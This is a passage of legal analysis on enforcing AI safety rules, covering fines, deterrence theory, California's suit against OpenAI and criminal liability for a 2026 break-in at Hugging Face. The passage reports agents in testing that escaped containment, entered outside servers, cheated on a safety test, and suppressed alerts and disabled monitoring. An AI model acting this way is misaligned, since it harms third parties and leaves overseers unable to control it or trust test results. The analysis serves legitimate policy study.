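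A company that is cut off from a service often has no good way to object. Moonshot can't apply for the licence itself. The company that rents it computing power has to apply, and may decide that a Chinese customer isn't worth the trouble. BIS put the rule into effect before asking for comments, which it is accepting until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS also now says that a 2023 rule already covered data centres whose main user was Chinese, and has told companies that broke that rule to report themselves.

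Britain's system is fairer, because Ofcom has to persuade a court, but more than a year of work on the suicide forum produced no order. A reasonable compromise for urgent cases would be a short suspension that lapses unless a judge extends it. The developer, not only its supplier, should have the right to be heard.

Governments can also use these powers for purposes unrelated to safety. The United States agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China in return for a 25% payment to the government, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The United Arab Emirates received licence-free access to advanced chips while reaffirming its promises to invest in American data centres. Trump has said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back from blacklisting Megaspeed to avoid a dispute with China, according to UA.News' *US restricts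 Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips*.

Defenders can reply that officials may misuse any strong power, and that Congress could limit this power to specific breaches of a safety law. Such a limit would help in cases like the Pentagon's designation, where a company can show a judge that the government acted for the wrong reason. It would help less when officials spare a favoured company, because there may be no one with both a reason and the right to sue.

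## Fines and civil penalties

A fine makes breaking a rule more expensive but leaves a developer free to sell its models and buy chips. A regulator can impose an administrative fine by its own decision, and a company that objects has to challenge it in court. The European Commission can fine AI providers in this way, and the EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A judge imposes a civil penalty, so under SB 53, California's Attorney General has to sue an unwilling developer and win to make it pay.

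Both kinds of penalty go to public funds, and a developer can owe one even if nobody was hurt, for example because it failed to file a report. Damages go to victims, who usually have to prove that the developer's carelessness or a defect in its product harmed them. Two proposals would change the rules on damages in opposite directions. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from a campaign group, would make developers pay for catastrophic harm, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, however careful they had been. It would not let them argue that the model acted on its own. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill separate from the state's new safety law, would shield developers from liability for harm on a similar scale. As introduced in February, it would protect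 any developer that had published a transparency report and published and followed a safety protocol, even if the developer's carelessness caused the harm, unless it acted intentionally or recklessly.

### The maximum penalties

Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to providers with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The same maximum applies whether the provider broke a safety duty or obstructed the Commission, for example by refusing access to a model. The 7% maximum often mentioned in news reports applies to practices the Act bans outright, such as social scoring.

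The American maximums are far lower. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the cut was one of several changes made to address opponents' concerns. New York also lowered its maximums. The RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the amended act allows $1 million and $3 million. Illinois also relies on civil penalties.

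The draft Great American AI Act, a federal bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan circulated in June, would set a penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would set a minimum penalty of $1 million for each day of a violation.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, has the lowest maximum fine, at 30 million won (about $20,000). A developer that neglects the act's safety duties for the largest models can be fined only if it then ignores a government order to correct the problem.

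These figures are hard to compare directly because the American penalties apply "per violation". If a developer ignores its own framework for 100 days while testing five models, a court might count one violation, five or 500. The maximum penalty under SB 53 could therefore be $1 million, $5 million or $500 million. The EU's percentage gives a clearer upper limit.

### Whether the fine outweighs the gain

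The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory of deterrence in "Crime and Punishment" (1968). He assumed that people break the law when they expect to do better by breaking it. In the simplest version, a fine deters a company if

*p × F > G*

where *p* is the chance that the company will have to pay, *F* is the size of the fine and *G* is what the company gains from the breach. A $10 million fine with a one in ten chance of being paid is worth $1 million to a company that cares only about averages, so it won't prevent a breach that earns $2 million.

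Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $50 billion. A 3% fine from the EU would be $1.5 billion, or eleven days' revenue. The $1 million penalty that SB 53 allows is about ten minutes' revenue. A penalty of $20 million a day would take about 15% of the developer's revenue for as long as the breach lasted.

Suppose the developer could gain $400 million by skipping four weeks of required safety tests and releasing a model early. The table shows the average cost of each penalty at different chances of having to pay it. The SB 53 figures are for a single violation, and the daily penalty figures are for 90 days.

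| Chance of paying | 3% of turnover ($1.5 billion) | One SB 53 penalty ($1 million) | $20 million a day for 90 days ($1.8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $75 million | $50,000 | $90 million |
| 25% | $375 million | $250,000 | $450 million |
| 50% | $750 million | $500,000 | $900 million |
| 100% | $1.5 billion | $1 million | $1.8 billion |

The EU fine deters this developer only if the chance of paying the full amount is above about 27%. The daily penalty deters it only if that chance is above 22%. Even if the state is certain to win, the SB 53 penalty deters the developer only if a court counts more than 400 violations.

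A daily penalty may be too small to deter a developer if the model brings in more than the penalty each day. If the model brings in $14 million a day, a $20 million penalty makes it pointless to keep selling. But if the model accounts for half of the developer's revenue, it brings in $68 million a day, and the developer could pay the penalty and keep $48 million. Daily penalties work best when the authority already knows about the breach, such as when a company openly defies an order, because the company is then likely to have to pay.

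A developer is usually much less likely to pay a penalty when the breach happens inside the company. Someone has to discover the breach, the authority has to decide to sue, and a judge has to agree. If each of the first two steps has a 50% chance and the last has an 80% chance, the developer pays one time in five. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen similarly told the Washington Examiner, speaking of the Great American AI Act, that "it's just words on paper" without federal staff to pursue violations.

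Becker recognised that governments could make up for a low chance of punishment by raising fines, which costs much less than hiring investigators. If a breach does $100 million of harm and the state catches one offender in five, a fine of $500 million makes offenders pay $100 million on average. But legislatures cap fines, and the American caps are too low for this to work against a large developer. Becker also reported that people with experience of the courts commonly believe the chance of conviction affects crime more than the severity of the punishment does.

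A court can also strengthen a fine by taking away the developer's gain, which lawyers call disgorgement. In the example, a fine would have to exceed $1.6 billion to deter a developer with a 25% chance of being caught. If the developer also had to give up the $400 million gain whenever it was caught, the fine would only have to exceed $1.2 billion. The fine must still be large because the developer keeps the whole gain in the three out of four cases where it isn't caught.

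Becker's model leaves out some reasons a developer might obey, such as fear of bad publicity or its staff's belief that the tests are a good idea. It also leaves out managers' personal incentives to disobey. Managers who skip the tests may collect a bonus this year for an early launch, while the shareholders pay the fine several years later. A fine large enough to make skipping the tests unprofitable for the company may therefore still not deter its managers.

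### Fines as prices

A company that compares a fine with its profits and decides to pay is treating the fine as a price. Legal scholar Robert Cooter's "Prices and Sanctions" (1984) defines a price as what someone pays to do something allowed, such as parking in a paid space, and a sanction as a penalty for doing something forbidden, such as parking in front of a fire station.

Cooter argued that people respond differently to prices and sanctions. If the price of parking goes up a little, people park a little less. But a sanction makes costs jump as soon as someone crosses the legal line, so most people stay just on the right side of it. Moving the line therefore changes their behaviour a great deal, while doubling an already severe sanction hardly changes it.

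If lawmakers know how much harm an activity does but not how much of the activity there should be, they should charge a price equal to the harm. If they know what people should do but can't put a figure on the harm, they should set a standard and back it with a sanction. AI safety seems closer to the second case. Nobody can put a precise figure on the harm from a 1% higher risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, but it is fairly easy to say that a developer should test for this risk before releasing the model.

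SB 53's fine is meant as a sanction, since the law forbids a developer to depart from its published framework. But for a company earning $50 billion a year, the fine is so small that it looks more like a low price for departing from the framework. New York's maximum triples for repeated violations, which is more typical of a sanction, because prices don't usually rise when a customer returns.

The best-known evidence that people can treat a fine as a price comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. In "A Fine Is a Price" (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten centres for 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait when they were late. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. In the fifth week six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for each child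 whose parents were more than ten minutes late. The other four centres introduced no fine.

Late arrivals at the six centres rose over the next few weeks and settled at about twice their earlier level. There was no such rise at the other four. In week 17 the six centres dropped the fine, but parents kept coming late just as often.

Gneezy and Rustichini suggested two explanations. One is that parents had felt guilty about imposing on the teachers, and the fine let them feel that they were buying extra childcare. The other is that parents hadn't known what would happen if they were often late, and they learned from the small fine that it wouldn't be anything serious, such as the centre refusing to take their child. They would still have known this after the fine was removed, which would explain why they kept coming late.

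The experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, and it doesn't show that a large fine would backfire. Only six day-care centres in one city fined parents for lateness, and these parents may not have been typical. The fine was also small. Steven Levitt and Stephen Dubner pointed out in *Freakonomics* (2005) that a parent could be late every day for about $60 a month, a sixth of the normal fee. Becker's model predicts that such a fine would deter little lateness, but it doesn't explain why lateness rose.

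It is also unclear how far the result applies to companies. A developer's lawyers already know the maximum penalty, so introducing a fine wouldn't ease the company's guilt as it might a parent's. But the second explanation could easily apply. Before SB 53, a developer that ignored its own safety promises didn't know how California would respond and might have feared something drastic. A maximum fine of $1 million could reassure it, if it believed the state would use no other law.

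### California's suit against OpenAI

California has used other laws. On 16 November 2026, its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the July break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws.

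The suit makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled people about how safely it tested its models and that it let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second claim is that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms a whole community, such as polluting a river.

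Beyond Hugging Face, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that during testing it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. IBTimes UK cautions that these are incidents the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

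Bonta writes in the complaint that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, days after the attack, but in its August report the company credited its own security alert. The difference could matter at trial, because the case depends partly on how well OpenAI was monitoring its tests.

The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, its business arm. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000. But courts can count violations in other ways. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson under the state's consumer protection laws for misleading marketing of surgical mesh. The trial judge had set $1,250 for each of a very large number of communications. If a court counted one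 violation for each of a million misled users of OpenAI's products, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each defendant. Florida's suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT, filed in June, seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026).

Bonta also wants the court to take away any profits OpenAI made through the alleged misconduct. Those profits would be hard to calculate because OpenAI never sold the research prototype that caused most of the damage. The state would probably have to show that unsafe testing helped OpenAI release its other models sooner or more cheaply.

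The injunction could change OpenAI's behaviour more than the money would. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force the company to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments. If OpenAI then disobeyed the injunction, it would be in contempt of court, and the judge could impose further penalties until it complied. An order could give California something close to the safety standard that SB 53 lacks, though only for one company's tests.

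### Why the suit doesn't rely on SB 53

Neither claim is brought under SB 53. The complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute. Bonta could still bring SB 53 into the Unfair Competition Law claim, because that law lets the state treat a breach of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, which would breach SB 53 if those policies were part of OpenAI's published framework.

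The most likely reason for not suing directly under SB 53 is that the law fits the break-in poorly. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators amended the bill so that several kinds of incident must be reported only if they cause actual harm, such as death or injury. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake.

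The remedies are probably another reason. SB 53 provides for a civil penalty, while the older laws also let a judge order OpenAI to change how it tests models, and they don't require the state to show a catastrophic risk. But this flexibility makes it harder for developers to know what the older laws require. SB 53 specifies which documents a developer has to publish, whereas a developer can't look up how secure a testing environment must be to avoid becoming a public nuisance.

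OpenAI could argue that it has already fixed the problem, so there is no longer a nuisance to stop. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports. He added that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) also notes that OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, which makes it harder to argue that the problem is fixed.

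Pusateri's complaint about being singled out has some basis. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and other groups told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them. That is a good argument for a rule that covers every developer, though it wouldn't excuse OpenAI if its testing was unsafe. In August, OpenAI had itself asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

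Bonta's office had received an accusation that fitted SB 53 much better. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI said it believed it was complying with the law. The Attorney General's office told Fortune (2026) that it could neither confirm nor deny any investigation.

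No court has yet ruled on either claim in the November suit.

### Fines that nobody can collect

A fine can't deter a company that won't or can't pay it. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this in "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986). Suppose a start-up with $200 million in assets could cause $1 billion of damage. Even if it is liable for all of it, it can lose at most $200 million, so it will take precautions as if the damage were only $200 million. It also has less reason to buy insurance, because part of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on other people.

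A large enough disaster would cost more than even the largest developers could pay. A pandemic that a model helped to start, for example, could cost trillions of dollars. Raising the maximum fine above what a company owns doesn't help. Shavell discussed alternatives such as compulsory insurance and minimum assets, which make a company secure the money in advance, and safety rules that apply before anything goes wrong.

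A company with plenty of money can also keep it out of the regulator's reach. Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs of people from the internet and built a facial recognition service for police forces. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the French authority added €5.2 million the next year because Clearview had not complied with its order. The Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview replied that it had no place of business or customers in the EU, and called the Dutch decision unenforceable.

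Clearview was probably right that the European fines would be hard to enforce. American courts often enforce foreign judgments that award damages to a victim, but they traditionally don't collect another country's penalties. The European authorities would have needed to find assets in Europe, where Clearview had none they could easily seize.

In October 2025 noyb, a privacy group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Austrian law makes some serious privacy breaches crimes. A conviction wouldn't make the fines easier to collect in New York, but managers facing an arrest warrant could no longer travel safely to Europe. The Dutch authority had already said it was looking into whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible.

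Ofcom had similar trouble with 4chan, an American message board. The Online Safety Act allows fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. In March 2026 it added fines of £520,000, mostly for failing to check users' ages. 4chan refused to pay. It had already sued Ofcom in Washington, arguing that a British regulator couldn't apply its rules to an American company with no British operations.

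Most frontier developers would give up a great deal by refusing to pay a fine. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have offices and paying customers in Europe, and national authorities in the EU must enforce the Commission's fines much as they would a court judgment. Fines would be harder to collect from a developer that has no European office and publishes its weights for free. Europeans could download and use its models even if the company had no money in Europe for the Commission to take.

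## Criminal liability under existing law

A regulator and a criminal court can fine a developer the same amount, but only the court finds the developer guilty. Henry M. Hart, a Harvard law professor, argued in "The Aims of the Criminal Law" (1958) that crime is set apart by the community's moral condemnation, which a conviction expresses.

### What the state has to prove

A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil claim usually only has to be more likely true than not. If a case depends on whether a manager knew about a dangerous fault, and the evidence makes it 80% likely that they did, the state should win in a civil court but lose in a criminal one.

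Most crimes require both a forbidden act, or a failure to do something the law requires, and a guilty state of mind (mens rea). Most ordinary American offences require the defendant to have acted knowingly, according to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a lawyers' guide to criminal liability for generative AI. Acting knowingly means being aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal. Some regulatory crimes, including export violations, require the defendant to have acted wilfully, which means also knowing that the conduct was unlawful.

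Recklessness, a lower level of fault than knowledge, means consciously taking a serious and unjustified risk. Negligence means failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Ordinary negligence usually leads to a claim for damages rather than a prosecution.

Legislators can't always escape these demands by calling a penalty administrative. In *Engel and Others v. the Netherlands* (1976), a case about soldiers punished by the army, the European Court of Human Rights considered how national law classified the offence, what kind of offence it was, and how severe a penalty the person risked. The national classification is only a starting point, and either of the other two criteria can make a case criminal. The court held that two days' strict arrest was too light to do so, but that the risk of several months in a disciplinary unit was severe enough.

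A large fine under the EU AI Act probably counts as criminal on this test, because its purpose is to deter and it can exceed a billion euros. The EU's own courts use the same criteria. The Commission can still impose such fines. In *Menarini v. Italy* (2011), the human rights court treated a €6 million competition fine as criminal, but accepted that an authority could impose it as long as a court could later review the whole case. So a developer facing an EU fine gets some of the rights of a criminal defendant, such as the presumption of innocence, but won't have a criminal conviction if it loses.

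### Convicting a company

A company can't intend anything by itself, so courts need a rule about whose state of mind counts as the company's. Under the very broad American rule, respondeat superior, a company is guilty if an employee, even quite a junior one, commits a crime in the course of the job and means, at least partly, to benefit the company. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld a railroad's conviction because an assistant traffic manager had paid illegal rebates to a favoured customer.

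Some American courts go further and add together what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court allowed a jury to treat the bank as knowing everything its employees collectively knew. Other courts have been wary of this, since a company could then be convicted even if nobody in it had a guilty mind.

British courts have traditionally judged a company's guilt by the conduct of its most senior people. Under *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972), only those who were the company's "directing mind and will" counted, and the manager of a single supermarket did not. This made large companies harder to convict than small ones, whose owners tend to take decisions themselves. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 relaxed the rule for fraud, bribery and other economic crimes, making a company guilty if a senior manager commits one while acting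 within their authority. In 2025 the government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill to extend this change to all crimes.

The choice of rule would matter in a case like the Hugging Face break-in, where an OpenAI team had seen early warning signs that the company's leaders didn't grasp. An American prosecutor could attribute the team's knowledge to OpenAI, while a prosecutor under the older British rule would have to prove that the leaders themselves knew.

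### Convicting a manager

The simplest way to convict a manager is to prove that they committed the crime themselves, for example by ordering it or by lying to an investigator. This is often difficult in a large company, because the people who make a dangerous decision may know only some of the relevant facts.

For a few offences, American courts can convict executives without proof that they knew about the violation. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the president of a small drug company was convicted after it shipped mislabelled and substandard drugs, although nobody had shown that he knew about the shipments. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act made the shipments a crime without requiring a guilty mind, and the court held that anyone with a responsible share in them could be guilty.

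*United States v. Park* (1975) applied this to the head of a much larger business. John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats and mice in its warehouses and wrote to Park about them. He gave the problem to subordinates he trusted, but when the inspectors returned to the Baltimore warehouse, they still found signs of rodents. Park was convicted and fined $250, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and hadn't done so. An officer can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the breach.

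The responsible corporate officer doctrine would suit AI companies quite well, because someone at the company usually has the authority to stop a test or delay a release. But the doctrine is an interpretation of particular statutes, mainly on food, drugs and the environment. A prosecutor can't apply it to an AI developer until a legislature makes the underlying safety failure a crime, and California's SB 53 creates no criminal offences.

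Britain's Online Safety Act solves the problem of finding the right manager by letting Ofcom, when it demands information from a company, require the company to name a senior manager who can ensure it complies. If the company then commits an offence by failing to answer properly, the named manager is also guilty unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

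The offence punishes a manager only for the company's failure to give Ofcom information, so it does not apply to a manager who answers Ofcom's requests promptly, even if the service is dangerous. The Act has a separate offence for companies that fail to comply with certain Ofcom decisions about protecting children, and managers can also be liable for that if they consented to the breach or neglected their duties. Neither offence covers how a developer tests a frontier model before release.

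### The break-in under computer-misuse law

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA). If an OpenAI engineer had personally broken into Hugging Face, they would almost certainly have committed a crime. *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own*, a commentary on the legal news site Above the Law, argued that OpenAI's own announcement seemed to contain every element of the offence. That is nearly right about what happened to the servers, but the commentary doesn't address who committed the offence.

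The most promising charge for a prosecutor is reckless damage. The table goes through what the government would have to prove, following the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Reckless Damage to a Protected Computer*, which federal judges in California can use.

| Element | What happened in July | How hard to prove |
|---|---|---|
| A protected computer | Hugging Face used the servers to run an online business | Easy |
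| Access without authorisation | Agents used exposed credentials and ran code on 41 servers | Easy |
| The defendant intended that access | No public evidence that any person chose or approved it | Very hard |
| The access caused damage | Agents took full control of at least one server | Fairly easy, though copying data alone may not count |
| The defendant was reckless about the damage | OpenAI had switched off safeguards and had early warnings | Open to argument |

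In *AI Gone Rogue*, an August alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue that OpenAI could face liability under this provision. They point to the disabled safeguards and to the one connection OpenAI had left from the test environment to the outside world, which ran through third-party software. A prosecutor could call this reckless disregard of a known risk.

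The statute, in the text published by govinfo, covers someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result. The word "recklessly" applies only to the damage, and being reckless about whether a model might break into a computer isn't the same as intending it to. A lesser offence in the next paragraph of the statute requires no guilty state of mind about the damage, but the access must still be intentional. The offence of obtaining information from someone else's computer would otherwise fit the stolen test solutions, but it also requires intentional access.

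Cohen and colleagues' best precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and disabled many computers. He hadn't meant to cause damage, and he gave the program no further instructions after releasing it. An appeals court upheld his conviction anyway, because the law at the time required only that he intend the unauthorized access. But Morris had written his program to enter computers he had no right to use, whereas OpenAI's staff had tried to keep their models inside a test. The case is therefore good authority against a developer that deliberately releases a hacking agent, but not much help against one whose agent escapes.

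Their other example has a similar weakness. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), owners complained that a remote software update had damaged their cars, and a court held that they had adequately alleged intent. But Porsche had chosen to send the update to those cars. The ruling also came in a civil case, before either side had proved anything.

### Whether the model's conduct can count as OpenAI's

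A prosecutor might try to avoid the problem by treating the agents like employees. Under *New York Central*, a court would then ask whether the agents had acted within the scope of their "employment" and meant to benefit OpenAI. A model can't be a defendant, because the law doesn't recognise it as a person, but Just Security expects companies to face more criminal liability for what their AI agents do as the agents are given more decisions to make.

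Even if a court accepts the comparison, it is uncertain whether the company would be liable. The agents' job was to exploit software, which helps the prosecutor. But they were looking for the answers to a test, and cheating on a safety test makes the result useless to the developer, so it is hard to see this as an attempt to benefit the company. The prosecutor would also have to persuade a jury that a model can have legal intent, and no court has decided that it can.

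Courts have had less difficulty in civil cases. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible after its website chatbot misinformed a customer about fares, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser that shopped through customers' Amazon accounts after Amazon had withdrawn permission. A judge found that Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims, although her order is on hold during an appeal. But an airline can be liable for careless information even if nobody intended to mislead, and Perplexity had built Comet to enter customers' accounts.

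Federal law also has an old rule that a person who wilfully causes another to commit a crime is as guilty as if they had committed it personally, even if the other party is innocent. This would cover an employee who told an AI agent to steal Hugging Face's data. Without such an instruction, the prosecutor still has to prove what a human being intended.

The case for criminal liability would be stronger if a manager had learned that agents were logging into strangers' accounts and had kept the test running to see how far they would get. The manager would then have known that further intrusions were practically certain, which courts often treat as equivalent to intent. The public record doesn't show anything like this. OpenAI's staff connected their models to the break-in on 20 July, after the main attack was over.

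A court can also treat wilful blindness as knowledge. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) cites *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), in which the Supreme Court required that the defendant believe a fact is probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. OpenAI wasn't running its reasoning monitor on the July tests. That would be strong evidence of wilful blindness if someone had left the monitor off to avoid finding out about escapes, but only evidence of carelessness if nobody had got round to switching it on.

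The law firm Alston & Bird distinguishes three cases: an agent that a user tells to hack, one that receives vague instructions, and one that does something nobody could reasonably have expected. The Hugging Face case falls between the last two, because OpenAI had asked the models to hack, but not to hack anyone outside the test. The firm thinks intent would be hard to prove for unexpected conduct, though earlier warnings or disabled safeguards, both present in OpenAI's case, could change the analysis.

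In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order can make a prosecution more likely, but prosecutors must still prove every element of the offence. Britain has a similar problem with the Computer Misuse Act 1990, where the law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap over whether negligently or recklessly releasing a dangerous system should be an offence.

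### Does knowing that a model is dangerous make a developer reckless?

If Congress removed the word "intentionally" and made it a crime to cause a break-in recklessly, proving that OpenAI knew its models could hack would still not be enough, because that ability was the reason for testing them. Recklessness would also depend on what precautions OpenAI took and how it responded when something went wrong, just as it would for an anthrax laboratory with its locks, its ventilation and its response to a leak.

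The usual American definition of recklessness comes from the Model Penal Code, an influential draft criminal code from 1962. It also requires that taking the unjustified risk be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. OpenAI could argue that testing dangerous abilities is justified because it protects the public, and that the company had cut off direct internet access. A prosecutor would reply that the test didn't require such weak containment or poor monitoring.

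Ryan Calo, a law professor who co-directs the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He described a reckless developer as one that is "substantially certain the crime would occur" and goes ahead anyway. That standard is too high for recklessness, since near certainty is closer to the usual definition of knowledge. But his conclusion seems right for July, because a prosecutor would need evidence that particular people understood the risk of an escape.

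In a civil complaint, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. Whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them may not matter much in the civil case. A criminal case could depend on it, because ignoring a sign could be reckless, while missing it would be negligent at most.

Juries and prosecutors have been reluctant to call companies reckless over dangerous products. According to Just Security, an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide after a Pinto's fuel tank caught fire and killed three people, despite evidence that the company knew about the design flaw. After an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the backup driver instead.

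In the guide's example of a successful case, Marjorie Knoller kept two very large dogs in a San Francisco apartment building and ignored warnings to muzzle and train them. The dogs got out of control or threatened people and other animals about 30 times, and eventually killed a neighbour. A jury convicted Knoller of second-degree murder. The California Supreme Court held in 2007 that murder of this kind requires the defendant to be aware of endangering someone's life, and that a general sense that the dogs were trouble is not enough.

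A prosecutor would want to compare Knoller's 30 incidents with the more than 80 times that OpenAI, according to the California complaint, lost control of agents during testing. The comparison works only if many of OpenAI's incidents came before the break-in and the people in charge knew about them. The complaint's opening allegations don't establish either point.

Awareness of the risk will be easier to prove if a similar incident happens again. In August a coalition of states demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that had led to the hack until it could show it was in control, according to Business Standard's *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026). Other developers also know about this from the news. Calo said that proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

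A recklessness standard can also favor developers that don't look for risks. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record the risks they considered before reducing a model's safeguards for a test, since a careful analysis can rebut a charge of recklessness. But if the test goes wrong, the same record proves that the company knew about the risk. A developer that never looked for the risk might be merely negligent. The doctrine of wilful blindness only partly closes this gap, because it requires a deliberate choice not to look, and many companies that fail to look never made that choice.

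### Offences that fit better

An offence based on what people at the company did or failed to do would avoid most of these problems. The prosecutor could point to a missing safeguard, an unreported accident or a false answer without having to consider the model's intent.

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 shows how such an offence can work. Employers must run their business so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, they don't expose the public to risks to health or safety. Breach is a crime even if nobody gets hurt, and the employer has to prove that it did what was reasonably practicable. If a similar duty applied to an AI laboratory, a prosecution would focus on how well the laboratory contained its agents rather than on what the agents did. The Act wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face break-in, though, because stolen test solutions and compromised servers don't by themselves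 endanger anyone's health.

The usual objection to strict-liability offences, which require no guilty mind, is that they make people criminals for honest mistakes. In *Dotterweich* the Supreme Court answered that Congress could put this burden on people who were able to find out about the danger, because the public had no way to protect itself. That is a decent argument for small fines like Park's, but a much weaker one for sending a manager to prison. The threat of prison might also discourage capable people from taking responsibility for safety.

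Under a general federal statute, anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement to a federal agency can go to prison for up to five years, even if they had no duty to answer. A developer can decline to submit a model to the government's voluntary testing scheme, but if it submits one, staff who lie about the model's test results risk prosecution. Falsifying or destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years in prison.

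Prosecutors have already used this approach in the technology industry. In 2022 a jury convicted Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing the Federal Trade Commission by concealing a hack while the agency was investigating the company's data security. The government didn't have to prove that Uber's security practices were criminal. Sullivan received probation.

California's accusation that OpenAI obstructed its investigation is part of a civil suit. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company had engaged "constructively" with the Attorney General's office, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. A sparse or heavily redacted answer to a subpoena isn't necessarily a crime, and a company can have lawful reasons for withholding material. A prosecutor would need evidence of worse conduct, such as a deliberate lie or a deleted file.

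A company that defies a specific order is even easier to prosecute, because the order is evidence of what the company knew. The penalties behind the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic worked this way.

### Criminal proceedings so far

No court has convicted an AI developer, or anyone who runs one, of a crime for a safety failure in a frontier model. Prosecutors have not announced charges over the Hugging Face break-in, although KQED reported that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) reported that civil claims would most likely rest on negligence.

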